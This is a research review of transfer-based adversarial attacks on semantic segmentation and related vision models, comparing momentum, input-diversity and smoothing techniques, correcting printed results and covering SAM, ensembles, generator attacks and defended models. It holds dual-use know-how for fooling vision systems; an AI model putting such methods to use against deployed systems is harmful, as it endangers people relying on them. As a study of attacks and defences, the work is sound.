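|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC: ResNet50 → ResNet101 | 77.9 | 42.32 | 38.71 | 29.29 | 26.10 | 20.05 |
| VOC: ResNet50 → VGG | 65.1 | 56.81 | 51.93 | 50.35 | 42.46 | 31.00 |
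| VOC: ResNet101 → ResNet50 | 75.2 | 35.64 | 35.43 | 25.45 | 22.44 | 19.20 |
| VOC: ResNet101 → VGG | 65.1 | 56.73 | 52.35 | 50.29 | 43.41 | 32.56 |
| VOC: VGG → ResNet50 | 75.2 | 19.89 | 22.72 | 17.47 | 16.07 | 16.15 |
| VOC: VGG → ResNet101 | 77.9 | 29.81 | 32.62 | 25.36 | 22.33 | 22.52 |
| Cityscapes: ResNet50 → ResNet101 | 76.4 | 29.90 | 25.62 | 19.25 | 13.98 | 8.92 |
| Cityscapes: ResNet50 → MobileNet | 72.8 | 39.87 | 32.31 | 25.80 | 17.54 | 7.90 |
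| Cityscapes: ResNet101 → ResNet50 | 77.5 | 20.64 | 19.84 | 15.44 | 11.02 | 11.51 |
| Cityscapes: ResNet101 → MobileNet | 72.8 | 38.75 | 32.71 | 26.83 | 16.65 | 10.49 |
| Cityscapes: MobileNet → ResNet50 | 77.5 | 47.43 | 38.86 | 34.00 | 29.76 | 12.85 |
| Cityscapes: MobileNet → ResNet101 | 76.4 | 54.50 | 47.96 | 43.50 | 34.58 | 20.01 |

In all twelve transfers, NI was the strongest single technique, followed by DI and then TI. On average, NI lowered the target's mIoU by 14.7 points more than PGD did, DI by 9.1 and TI by 3.4. TI did worse than PGD in both transfers from the FCN.

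### Better directions or larger perturbations?

Momentum also makes the perturbation larger within the same budget, which complicates this ranking. The next table shows each attack's relative success, $S_r$, and its root-mean-square change in grey levels, calculated from the PSNR, for two of the twelve transfers. The budget allows a maximum change of eight grey levels.

| Attack | VOC: ResNet50 → ResNet101 | Change | Cityscapes: MobileNet → ResNet50 | Change |
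|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.1% | 7.9 | 56.7% | 8.0 |
| PGD | 45.7% | 2.6 | 38.8% | 2.6 |
| TI | 50.3% | 2.8 | 49.9% | 2.7 |
| DI | 62.4% | 2.6 | 56.1% | 2.6 |
| NI | 66.5% | 5.8 | 61.6% | 5.8 |
| Combined | 74.3% | 5.8 | 83.4% | 5.8 |

DI transfers better than PGD without perturbing the image more. In the VOC transfer, both attacks had a PSNR of 39.70 dB, so DI must have found better directions for the same amount of change. From the FCN surrogate, DI's perturbations were slightly fainter than PGD's (37.39 dB compared with 36.73 dB) and still transferred better.

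NI's lead over DI is harder to interpret. At 32.84 dB, NI's root-mean-square change is about 2.2 times DI's, and DI might perform as well if it could use as much of the perturbation budget.

FGSM provides a rough control for perturbation size, because it uses nearly the whole budget but takes its direction from a single gradient. It transferred better than PGD in six of the twelve cases: from the two ResNets to the FCN, and in all four transfers to or from MobileNet. In five of those six it also beat DI. In the other six, FGSM left the target's mIoU 9 to 18 points higher than PGD did. A larger perturbation therefore seems to help most when the backbones are very different, except when the FCN is the surrogate. NI beat FGSM in all twelve transfers with a smaller perturbation, so its success isn't due to size alone.

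These results still don't show whether momentum or resizing gives the better direction. Extending every finished perturbation to the full budget, as in the proposed comparison of joint rescaling and masking, would show which does.

The combined attack and NI can be compared directly because their PSNR differs by at most 0.06 dB for every surrogate. The gains from adding DI and TI to NI therefore come from better perturbation directions rather than larger perturbations. The two attacks also have close structural similarity, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern between two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For the ResNet50 surrogate on VOC, it was 0.591 under NI and 0.596 under the combined attack, so smoothing did not make the perturbation more conspicuous by this measure.

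### What the combination adds, and where it adds nothing

Adding DI and TI to NI lowered the target's mIoU by 3.2 to 16.9 points in nine of the twelve transfers. The two largest drops came when the surrogate was MobileNet, the smallest model, whose PGD perturbations had transferred worst on Cityscapes.

In the other three transfers the combination was slightly worse than NI. From the FCN, relative success went from 78.64% to 78.53% on ResNet50 and from 71.34% to 71.09% on ResNet101. From ResNet101 to ResNet50 on Cityscapes, it went from 85.78% to 85.15%. He and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, and differences this small may be chance. (In their small trial on Segment Anything, a transformer model, the combination also transferred less well than NI.)

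The Cityscapes case may be partly because NI had already brought the target down to 11.0%, leaving little room for improvement. But the combination brought two other Cityscapes targets below 9%, so 11.0% was not a hard limit.

The experiment does not show whether DI or TI produced the nine gains. He and colleagues ran five of the eight possible combinations of momentum, resizing and smoothing: PGD with none of them, each one alone, and all three together. They did not run NI with DI, NI with TI, or DI with TI.

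Against the FCN, with ResNet50 as the surrogate, DI alone gained 6.5 points over PGD and TI alone gained 4.9, which add up to 11.3 before rounding. Adding both to NI gained 11.5 points. With ResNet101 as the surrogate, the sum was 10.8 and the combined gain was 10.9. This suggests that both techniques contribute against the FCN, although two close matches could be a coincidence. In most of the other transfers, the combination gained much less than the sum, perhaps because momentum had already provided some of the same benefit.

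### Does the FCN result fit the absence of overfitting?

Gu and colleagues found rapid overfitting with ResNet-based surrogates but none with an FCN that uses a VGG16 backbone. If DI and TI worked only by preventing overfitting, they should help a ten-iteration attack on the ResNet surrogates and make little difference on the FCN. The combined attack follows this pattern on VOC.

Other results fit this explanation less well. DI alone still improved transfer from the FCN by 2.4 and 4.5 points, and joint rescaling had also improved it, so something else may have prevented a gain here.

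TI is one possible cause, because it weakened transfer from the FCN by 2.8 points on both targets. If DI and TI have similar effects with and without momentum, DI's gain and TI's loss would roughly cancel. Testing NI with DI but without TI would distinguish the two explanations. This attack should beat the full combination if TI is the problem, but do no better than NI alone if the FCN has nothing for augmentation to correct.

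It is unclear why smoothing hurts the FCN surrogate. PGD's perturbations from the FCN had a root-mean-square size of 3.7 grey levels, compared with 2.6 from the ResNets, which suggests that successive gradients from the FCN agree more often and cancel less. These gradients may contain less noise for a kernel to remove, so blurring would mostly destroy useful detail. This explanation is speculative, and the image-quality figures for PGD on the FCN may be wrong, because its structural similarity is 0.511, almost the same as FGSM's, while DI and TI have values near 0.74 at a similar PSNR.

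Liang and Pun cite these experiments as evidence that transformation attacks can do worse on segmentation than attacks with no transformation. They attribute this to misaligned labels, but that explanation doesn't work for TI, because TI never moves the image. TI was the only technique here that ever did worse than PGD when used alone. Misaligned labels could still have made the DI step less effective in the combined attack.

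### Errors in the printed results

Most of the success rates that He and colleagues print follow from the mIoU values beside them, but several do not:

| Transfer on VOC | Attack | mIoU | Printed success | Recomputed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → VGG | Combined | 31.00 | 46.57% | 52.4% |
| ResNet101 → VGG | Combined | 32.56 | 48.82% | 50.0% |
| VGG → ResNet50 | TI | 22.72 | 63.84% | 69.8% |

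The first two errors appear to come from putting NI's success rates into the formula in place of the combined attack's mIoU. NI's rates in the same two transfers are 0.3478 and 0.3332, which give $1 - 0.3478/0.651 = 0.466$ and $1 - 0.3332/0.651 = 0.488$, matching the printed values. The recomputed rates are therefore almost certainly right, and the combination is stronger against the FCN than the paper reports.

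For TI, the mIoU may be the misprint. A success rate of 63.84% corresponds to an mIoU of 27.2%, which differs from the printed 22.72% by one repeated digit. If 27.2% is correct, smoothing weakened this transfer by 7.3 points instead of 2.8, and the case for cancellation in the combined attack is less clear. Several success rates for IAA, an attack that modifies the surrogate's structure, also do not match their mIoUs.

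The last column of the combined attack's results on Cityscapes is labelled FCN on VGG16, but it must refer to MobileNet. Its NI values are identical to the earlier ones for MobileNet, and the Cityscapes experiments did not include an FCN.

The text also contradicts the tables in places:

- It describes DI as transferring poorly on Cityscapes, with generally the lowest success rate. In the table, DI beats PGD, TI, SegPGD and DAG in all six Cityscapes transfers. The accompanying figure plots mIoU, where lower is better, but the text discusses it as a success rate. A misread axis may explain the mistake, although it would have made NI look worse still.
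- It credits NI with the strongest attack on the surrogate itself for all three VOC models. The table supports this only for ResNet101.
- The conclusion recommends a surrogate with residual connections, on the grounds that it transfers better to models without them than the other way round. On VOC the opposite happened. PGD from the FCN had success rates of 73.6% and 61.7% on the two ResNets, while PGD from the ResNets reached only about 13% on the FCN. The Cityscapes results can't rescue the claim, because MobileNetV2 has residual connections too.

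### The "two main factors"

According to the abstract, the two main factors behind a transferable attack are effective data augmentation together with "translation-invariant features", and a stabilised optimisation that finds the best direction of attack.

The evidence for augmentation with DI is good, since it improved all twelve transfers without enlarging the perturbation much. The evidence for TI is weaker, and He and colleagues did not measure whether any features were translation invariant.

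Momentum also improved every transfer, but this does not establish the proposed reason, because the paper doesn't measure whether successive update directions became more stable or came closer to an optimum. An evaluator with access to both models could compare the accumulated direction with the target's gradient. Momentum is not strictly necessary to improve transfer, since DI without it raised success from 45.7% to 62.4% in the first VOC transfer.

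The introduction adds a third factor, refining the network's structure, which IAA represents. IAA replaces the surrogate's activation functions with smoother ones and reweights its residual connections, using a search to choose the settings. It did 10 to 12 mIoU points worse than PGD between the two ResNets and about as well as PGD against the FCN. He and colleagues acknowledge that they could not confirm IAA's effectiveness and point to differences in implementation.

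The conclusion gives another list of factors: directly targeting wrong predictions, differences in network structure and gaps between data distributions. DAG is the attack that directly targets wrong predictions, and it transferred worse than PGD in all twelve cases. The factors are therefore better understood as labels for families of techniques than as causes the experiments isolated.

### Later tests of the separate techniques

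Park and colleagues tested NI, DI and TI separately in 2025, with the same budget but 20 iterations. Their convolutional surrogates were PSPNet and DeepLabv3, each on ResNet50 and ResNet101, and no target shared its surrogate's backbone. Averaged over these surrogates, the targets' mIoU was:

| Targets | PGD | TI | DI | NI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet and DeepLabv3 | 56.1 | 66.2 | 32.6 | 35.2 |
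| VOC, FCN-VGG16 | 46.7 | 37.4 | 39.0 | 34.5 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet and DeepLabv3 | 17.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 14.3 |

Momentum again beat PGD in all of these pairs. DI still beat PGD on VOC, where it even beat NI between ResNet-based models. On Cityscapes, however, DI did worse than PGD in six of eight pairs, although it had clearly beaten PGD between the ResNets in the 2023 experiments.

Misaligned labels are probably not the full explanation, although they are an obvious candidate because Cityscapes has many thin objects. In Liang and Pun's experiments with resizing on Cityscapes, leaving the labels fixed weakened the attack by only about two points of mIoU on average with a DeepLabv3 surrogate and about three with a SegFormer. The longer run or a different range of sizes could also be responsible. The simplest check would be to repeat both sets of experiments with the same DI code.

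The results for TI conflict even more sharply. *TranSegPGD* and Park and colleagues both transferred attacks from a PSPNet-ResNet50 to a PSPNet-ResNet101 on Cityscapes, with the same budget, step size and number of iterations. Under NI, the target's mIoU was similar in the two papers, at 16.7% and 15.1%. Under TI, it was 14.3% in one and 28.4% in the other, so smoothing appears slightly better than momentum or much worse, depending on the paper.

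Different kernels could produce such a gap, but none of the three papers gives a kernel width in its list of attack settings. In white-box tests on VOC, Park's TI left the surrogates with an mIoU of 18% to 27%, compared with 8% to 10% under PGD, while TI in the other two papers was almost as effective as PGD. Park's version therefore probably smooths much more heavily, or differs in some other way. Park and colleagues attribute TI's failure to improve with more iterations to the choice of kernel, but they tried only a Gaussian.

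In all three papers, smoothing works relatively well against an FCN on VGG16. In Park's results, it lowered that target's mIoU by 9 points more than PGD did, while raising the scores of the ResNet-based targets by 10. When the 2023 experiments used a ResNet as the source model, smoothing gained 4.9 and 4.4 points over PGD against the FCN but only 3.6 and 0.2 against the other ResNet. *TranSegPGD* reports that smoothing beat momentum by 1.3 points on the FCN but lost to it by 5.7 and 7.0 on the two ResNet101 models. Perhaps VGG-based models respond less to fine patterns, so an attack loses little when smoothing removes them. Confining perturbations to one band of frequencies at a time, as Sharma and colleagues did with classifiers, would test this on segmentation models.

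None of these later studies tests DI, TI and NI together. Liang and Pun come closest with DEM, which they ran with momentum but no smoothing kernel. It transferred well even with fixed labels, so strong transfer doesn't require TI. But without a result for momentum alone on the same models, we can't tell how much of that transfer comes from resizing.

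## Transformers, promptable segmentation and other dense tasks

Most experiments so far used convolutional surrogates, and the usual arguments for DI and TI depend on convolution. Many newer segmentation models are vision transformers, which process an image differently from the first layer on. Measurements on them suggest that DI and TI are poor choices for transformer surrogates.

### What a transformer changes

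A plain vision transformer splits the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector called a token, adds a position embedding that encodes where the patch is, and applies layers of attention, in which every token can draw on every other. SETR, an early transformer segmenter, works this way. SegFormer starts from small overlapping patches, shrinks its feature maps in stages as a convolutional network does, and has no position embeddings. Mask2Former predicts a set of masks with a class for each, and works with a convolutional or a transformer backbone. Swin, a common transformer backbone, restricts attention to small windows of neighbouring patches.

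In a plain transformer with 16-pixel patches, a 16-pixel shift moves the image by exactly one patch, while a smaller shift changes the contents of every patch. There are 256 distinct offsets, compared with 64 for a convolutional network with a total stride of eight. Even a one-patch shift matters, because each piece of the image gets a different position embedding. Averaging over real shifts should therefore add more variety than it does for a convolutional surrogate.

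TI blurs a single gradient instead of computing those shifted copies, and with a transformer that gradient can jump at patch borders. A 15 by 15 kernel fits inside a 16 by 16 patch only when centred on one of 4 of the patch's 256 pixels, so TI mixes gradients from different patches almost everywhere. This could remove artefacts of the surrogate's patch grid or destroy useful detail. We can't tell from the network's design which effect is stronger.

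Resizing changes the number of patches. A 512-pixel image is 32 patches wide, and at 90% of that size it is about 29, so a model with position embeddings has to interpolate them. Padding the image back to its original size avoids this but creates black patches that every other token can attend to. Some transformers also take only inputs of a fixed size, which *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) mentions as an obstacle when attacking Swin classifiers.

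### Results for SegFormer and Mask2Former

In their Cityscapes experiments, Park and colleagues also used the smallest SegFormer and a Mask2Former on Swin as both surrogates and targets, alongside their four convolutional models. The table gives the target's mIoU, averaged over the four convolutional models where they appear:

| Surrogate → target | Clean | PGD | NI | DI | TI | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
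| Convolutional → SegFormer | 60.6 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Convolutional → Mask2Former | 68.2 | 60.1 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 58.2 | 44.6 |
| SegFormer → convolutional | 65.8 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 52.9 | 17.0 |
| SegFormer → Mask2Former | 68.2 | 48.4 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 55.6 | 39.9 |
| Mask2Former → convolutional | 65.8 | 43.8 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| Mask2Former → SegFormer | 60.6 | 49.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 36.9 |

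With a transformer as the surrogate, TI transferred worse than PGD in all ten pairs, and DI did so in nine. TI perturbations computed on Mask2Former reduced its own score to 0.85% but lowered the convolutional targets' scores by only about six points. If smoothing the gradients preserved what networks have in common, we would expect it to improve transfer.

However, on convolutional targets, TI trailed PGD by only slightly more with the two transformer surrogates (16 to 19 points) than with convolutional ones (14), so much of the problem may lie in the kernel. DI's deficit grew more, from about 4 points between convolutional models to about 10 with the transformer surrogates. This increase could come from black padding and resized patches or from misaligned labels, and these results don't separate the two explanations.

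Momentum reliably improved transfer from convolutional surrogates to transformers, but results in the other direction conflict. Park found no gain from SegFormer to the convolutional targets. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, which introduces the BMAT attack, also used a SegFormer surrogate on Cityscapes, but there MI lowered the average mIoU of eight convolutional targets from 32.1% under PGD to 23.3%. PGD performed similarly in both papers, so the conflict is more likely due to the momentum settings than to the surrogates.

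Sharing a transformer design did not make transfer easier in the BMAT experiments. PGD left SETR at 43.2% when the surrogate was SegFormer and at 42.1% when it was a convolutional FCN. *SwitchPatch* (2025) reports better transfer from SegFormer to SETR for adversarial patches, which cover a visible part of the scene instead of changing every pixel slightly. Patches made on SegFormer succeeded against SETR in 54% to 60% of cases, compared with 28% to 39% for patches made on DeepLabv3.

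FSPGD, which attacks intermediate features, had the lowest score in every row of the table. Its lead was largest when attacks made on transformers were transferred to convolutional targets, which is also where DI and TI weakened attacks most. Transformers and convolutional networks evidently share weaknesses that a perturbation can exploit, but resizing or smoothing is a poor way to find them from a transformer.

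### The Segment Anything trial

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, is promptable. The user marks a point or draws a box, and the model returns a mask for the object there without naming its class. He et al. computed perturbations on the version with the smallest encoder, ViT-B (86 million parameters), and tested them on ViT-L (307 million) and ViT-H (632 million). They used point prompts and a stronger attack than in their main experiments, with a budget of 12/255 and 16 iterations.

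The perturbations transferred to both larger models and kept working when the prompt point moved. But perturbations made with NI, DI and TI together transferred less well than those made with NI alone. He et al. conjecture that methods developed for convolutional networks work less well on transformers, and Park's later results agree with this.

The trial is weak evidence for that conjecture. It consists of one figure showing predicted masks, with no scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. The three models also share a training recipe and differ mainly in encoder size, which makes this an easy case of transfer.

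Another possible explanation is that the point prompt stayed in place when DI resized the image. A point prompt is a pair of coordinates, so it has to move with the image, just as a label map does. Otherwise it may select something else, and the attack then works against the wrong mask. He and colleagues don't mention moving the prompt.

Much of the later work on SAM concerns transfer between prompts rather than between models. *Attack-SAM* (2023) found that a perturbation made for one point prompt left some masks intact at other points, and that using more points during the attack removed more of those masks. *Robust SAM* (2025) extends the study of transfer to different types of prompt on SAM and its successor SAM 2, which also handles video.

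Attacks on the image encoder don't need prompts. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes one such attack, UAD, which simulates spatial deformations of the image while disrupting the encoder's features. This resembles DI, but UAD's loss includes no prompt or mask that the deformations could misalign. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) notes that researchers had barely verified whether attacks on the encoder transfer to models built on SAM.

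Where later papers do test transfer between models, closeness to the surrogate seems to matter a great deal:

- *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) made perturbations on ViT-B at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. They generally transferred to other SAM variants, but MobileSAM, a compact version with a different encoder, resisted them better.
- *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) reports strong transfer from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1, which keeps the same interface and prediction mechanism.
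- *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that attacks designed for the original SAM fail on SAM 2.

Successful transfer from ViT-B to ViT-H is therefore little evidence of transfer to a model outside the original family. He's trial would be more informative if it reported mIoU for NI with and without each augmentation, moved the prompts correctly, and included SAM 2 and a convolutional model among the targets.

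### Boxes, object masks and depth

Other dense tasks raise the same alignment problem with different kinds of ground truth.

An object detector predicts a box and a class for each object. If an attack resizes or shifts the image, it can transform the box's coordinates exactly. Rotation is harder because boxes normally stay upright. A 100 by 20 pixel box rotated by 30 degrees needs an upright box of about 97 by 67 pixels to contain it. That is more than three times the area, and most of the new box may be background. Liang and Pun blame misaligned labels for failed attacks on detectors too. DAG also covered detection in 2017, but it doesn't transform the image, so it provides no evidence about augmentation.

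Instance segmentation requires a separate mask for each object, and an attack that transforms the image must transform every mask with it. *GenSeg* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared momentum with and without DI on this task. It used four models with very different designs (Mask R-CNN, YOLACT, PolarMask and Mask2Former), all with ResNet50 backbones, and measured average precision (AP), which is higher when a model finds more of the objects and masks them accurately. Over the twelve transfers between different models on Cityscapes, momentum alone lowered AP by 4.4 points on average, and momentum with DI lowered it by 5.5. Adding DI strengthened the attack in ten of the twelve transfers.

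The gain is consistent but small compared with the models' scores on clean images, which ranged from 24.7 to 37.4. Sharing a backbone helped much less than it did between PSPNet and DeepLabv3 in Gu's experiments. The prediction heads may matter more when they work so differently. The attacks also ran for only five iterations.

Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a class and also separates individual objects such as cars. If an attack moves the image's pixels, it has to move the class and object labels with them, and it can't average the label numbers of either kind. Zhang and colleagues measured panoptic quality (PQ), which combines how well a model finds objects with how accurately it outlines them. Across twelve transfers on Cityscapes, PGD lowered PQ by an average of 9.4 points and AutoPGD, which adapts its step size, by 9.3. Clean scores ranged from 54.7 to 64.3. Neither attack transforms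 its input, so these results don't measure the effect of augmentation.

Depth estimation predicts the distance to the surface at each pixel, so an attack that transforms the image may have to change the depth values as well as move them. If we enlarge an image by a quarter, a pedestrian 20 metres away looks the way a pedestrian 16 metres away would through the same camera. A model that estimates distance in metres without the camera's focal length as an input should therefore predict 16, so the attack has to resize the depth map and divide its values by 1.25. If the model does receive the focal length, the attack should change that input and leave the depths alone. Interpolation can also create surfaces that don't exist, such as one at 25 metres when it averages a post at 5 metres with a wall at 45. These points follow from geometry, and attack experiments would have to show how much they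 affect transfer.

### Using several surrogates

Augmentation imitates the effect of extra surrogate models, but an attacker with enough resources can use real ones. Cai, Tan and Asif introduced EBAD in 2023 for detection and segmentation. It maximises a weighted sum of the losses of several models. The weights matter because losses differ in scale. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +10 for one surrogate and −2 for each of two others. The unweighted sum is +6, so the attack increases the pixel's value, which lowers the loss on two of the three models. Scaling the gradients to equal size gives a sum of −1 and reverses the step.

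Accounts differ on how EBAD sets its weights. He and colleagues describe them as optimised for the target, while Song and colleagues describe an attack that needs no access to the target. This matters to an evaluator because EBAD is a pure transfer attack if its weights are based only on the surrogates, but partly a query attack if they are tuned on the target's responses.

Across Song and colleagues' twelve comparisons, EBAD lowered mIoU by an average of 43.0 points, compared with 29.8 for PGD and 41.8 for MI. EBAD perturbed the image no more than PGD did, whereas MI perturbed it more. However, EBAD ran at less than half PGD's speed.

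In the BMAT experiments, adding GCNet, a convolutional model, to SegFormer as the main surrogate gave almost no benefit. EBAD with both models left the eight convolutional targets at 32.0%, compared with 32.1% for PGD with SegFormer alone. PGD from a single convolutional surrogate, the FCN, left the other seven at 3% to 8%, so EBAD should have done much better if GCNet had contributed substantially. GCNet probably had very little weight in this implementation, so the result is weak evidence against ensembles.

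The choice of auxiliary model also matters. BMAT uses this model to find a good starting perturbation and briefly adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack. With DeepLabv3 on ResNet50 as the main surrogate, changing the auxiliary model from FCN to SegFormer lowered SETR's score from 45.5% to 41.9% but made the convolutional targets slightly harder to attack.

On classifiers, DI improved transfer from six surrogates at once in 2018, so the gains from ensembles and augmentation can add up. But they don't always. The BMAT paper includes ImageNet results for MBA, an ensemble method that added Inception v3 to a ResNet-50 surrogate. These are the success rates averaged over ten targets:

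| Attack | Without MBA | With MBA |
|---|---|---|
| TI | 14.5% | 19.1% |
| DI | 27.7% | 21.4% |
| DI with momentum | 39.5% | 43.9% |

Adding MBA to DI made the attack worse unless it also used momentum, possibly because random resizing and a varying surrogate together make each gradient too noisy, and momentum averages out some of the noise. Both segmentation comparisons ran EBAD without DI or TI, so neither shows whether DI or TI would add to EBAD's gains on segmentation.

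### Training a network to make perturbations

GenSeg replaces the optimisation for each image with a trained generator network. After training, the generator produces a perturbation in one forward pass. Training works as follows:

1. Pass the image and an augmented copy through the generator.
2. Blur each output with a Gaussian kernel and clip it to within 8/255 of its input.
3. Extract features from both results and from the clean image with a pretrained ResNet50 whose weights stay fixed.
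4. Update the generator to push the perturbed features away from the clean ones, with more weight on positions that have changed little.

Another loss uses the label map to compute the average feature of each class. It pushes features away from their own class's average and pulls the averages of different classes together. The attack therefore needs labelled images for training, but no labels afterwards.

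On PASCAL VOC, GenSeg lowered the mIoU of seven models by 46.0 to 56.2 points, including 56.2 and 50.1 on two Mask2Former models with Swin backbones. No iterative attack from a convolutional surrogate lowered the mIoU of either Mask2Former model by more than 15.5 points. On Cityscapes, GenSeg lowered AP for instance segmentation by 16.3 to 24.9 points and PQ for panoptic segmentation by 31.7 to 42.9 points.

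The baselines probably make this lead look larger than it is. The semantic comparison included neither momentum nor DI, and each attack ran for five iterations. SegPGD from PSPNet-ResNet50 lowered DeepLabv3-ResNet50's score by only 26.3 points, whereas in Gu's experiments five iterations of plain BIM lowered it by about 72 points with the same source model. Differences between the trained models could explain some of that gap.

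GenSeg's results also suggest that the surrogate's architecture family matters less when an attack targets features. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet50 feature extractor with a Swin transformer, the drop on a PSPNet changed only from 55.4 to 56.1 points.

They also isolated the effect of augmentation during training, using one target for each task:

| Augmented copy | Semantic (mIoU drop) | Instance (AP drop) | Panoptic (PQ drop) |
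|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 13.5 | 30.5 |
| Gamma (brightness curve) | 52.5 | 17.1 | 35.4 |
| Pepper noise (random black pixels) | 54.7 | 16.5 | 37.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 55.4 | 17.6 | 37.6 |

Augmentation therefore adds to the generator's gains on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose transformations that leave every pixel in place, which keeps the features and masks aligned. Resizing could help too, but the attack would have to resize the masks and compare each feature with the matching position in the clean image. Every version in the table included the Gaussian blur, so its contribution is unknown.

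## Transfer to and from adversarially trained models

Adversarial training defends a model by attacking it while it learns. At each step, the training code computes a perturbation against the current model, then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ so that it labels the perturbed image correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,Y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{train}} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, Y) \Big].$$

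For segmentation, $L$ is the loss averaged over pixels, and the inner attack is usually a few steps of PGD or SegPGD. The defence's strength depends on the training budget $\epsilon_{train}$, the number of attack steps and the share of training images perturbed. Arnab and colleagues note that ImageNet classifiers trained on single-step attacks resisted other single-step attacks but remained as vulnerable to iterative ones as undefended networks. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) found in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* that perturbing every training image is key to achieving any robustness, though it somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

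### Defended models as targets

In 2021 Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3, both on ResNet50, using perturbations from undefended surrogates. (The caption for these results describes the perturbations as made on the defended models, but the table and the text treat those models as targets.) The mIoU on VOC was:

| Surrogate → defended target | Clean | Fixed size | Joint rescaling |
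|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-VGG → PSPNet | 73.46 | 67.66 | 66.89 |
| FCN-VGG → DeepLabv3 | 71.42 | 60.67 | 58.99 |
| PSPNet → PSPNet | 73.46 | 65.70 | 64.41 |
| PSPNet → DeepLabv3 | 71.42 | 59.48 | 57.58 |

Joint rescaling increased the drop in mIoU by 0.8 to 1.9 points on the defended targets. With the FCN as the source model, it had increased the drop by 17.6 and 22.3 points on undefended versions of the same two targets. The gain is smaller on the defended targets partly because the fixed-size attack did little damage to them, but it is also proportionally smaller. With the FCN as the source, rescaling made the drop 13% and 16% larger on the defended targets, compared with 36% and 48% on the undefended ones.

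In the third row, the surrogate and the target share an architecture and backbone but differ in training. The target lost only about eight points, whereas the undefended PSPNet fell to 5.1% under perturbations computed on it. An undefended model is therefore a poor surrogate for a defended one, even when the two have the same design.

Song and colleagues report a seemingly much better result for SegTrans, their region-masking attack. It reduced the mIoU of an undefended DeepLabv3+ to between 13% and 18%. When they adversarially trained one DeepLabv3+ with FGSM and another with SegPGD, SegTrans still brought both below 40%. They conclude that adversarial training weakens their attack only slightly, but if the defended scores are close to 40%, the defence restored more than 20 points.

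The two results don't necessarily conflict. The attack budgets are almost the same, at 0.03 and 8/255, but SegTrans uses nearly all of its budget. The surrogates also differ, and Song and colleagues used ResNet50 models to attack a ResNet101 target. Neither paper gives the training budget, and one of Song's two defences used FGSM, the single-step method that failed to protect classifiers against iterative attacks. Song and colleagues also don't state the defended model's clean mIoU in their text, so a score of 40% could be a large drop from 70% or a small one from 45%. A proper comparison would run both attacks on the same defended models and report each model's clean and white-box scores.

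### Defended models as surrogates

An attacker can also compute perturbations on an adversarially trained model. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that DI, which improves transfer from ordinary classifiers, often reduces transfer from robust ones. The title refers to their plot of transfer against DI's transformation probability $p$, in which the curves for the two kinds of surrogate diverge.

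Their main experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 16/255 and ten iterations of MI. Their version of DI shrinks the image to between 90% and 100% of its width and pads it back to its original size. All three surrogates are ResNet-50s. The targets were four undefended classifiers: Inception v3, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network. The table gives the average success rate on images that the target classifies correctly without an attack.

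| Surrogate | $p=0$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 31.2% | 45.3% | 48.2% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training, 2/255 | 77.8% | 74.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 70.5% | 65.9% | 61.9% | 58.2% |

Every increase in $p$ raised the standard surrogate's success rate and lowered that of the robust ones. Counting all images, including those the target gets wrong without an attack, DI at $p=1$ raised the standard surrogate's success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% and lowered the 4/255 surrogate's from 76.0% to 65.7%. This drop ranged from 5.1 points on Inception v3 to 16.2 on ConvNeXt-B. With DI, the robust surrogate still transferred better than the standard one.

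To isolate the strength of the training, Jiang and Chen kept the ResNet-50 design and the training method fixed and varied only $\epsilon_{train}$. On Swin-B, again counting all images, the success rates were:

| Training budget | MI | MI with DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
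| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

A very small amount of adversarial training more than doubled transfer, a far larger gain than DI gave the standard surrogate. On ViT-B, DI was clearly harmful only at training budgets of 2/255 and above.

The pattern extends beyond plain MI. When Jiang and Chen added DI to ten attacks, including Admix, SSM and BSR, transfer to Swin-B fell for all ten with a robust surrogate and rose for nine with a standard one. The average changes were modest, about −4 and +1 points respectively, and the ten results are not independent because the attacks shared images and models. SSM lost by far the most, 15.6 points, and the explanation Jiang and Chen had proposed for this failed their own test.

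### Why resizing might hurt

DI both resizes the image and moves it. Jiang and Chen tested the two effects separately, using a version of DI that enlarges the image. On robust surrogates, resizing weakened the attack by 9.7 points and moving the image weakened it by 2.3. On standard surrogates, resizing improved the attack by 4.4 points and moving the image improved it by 8.5.

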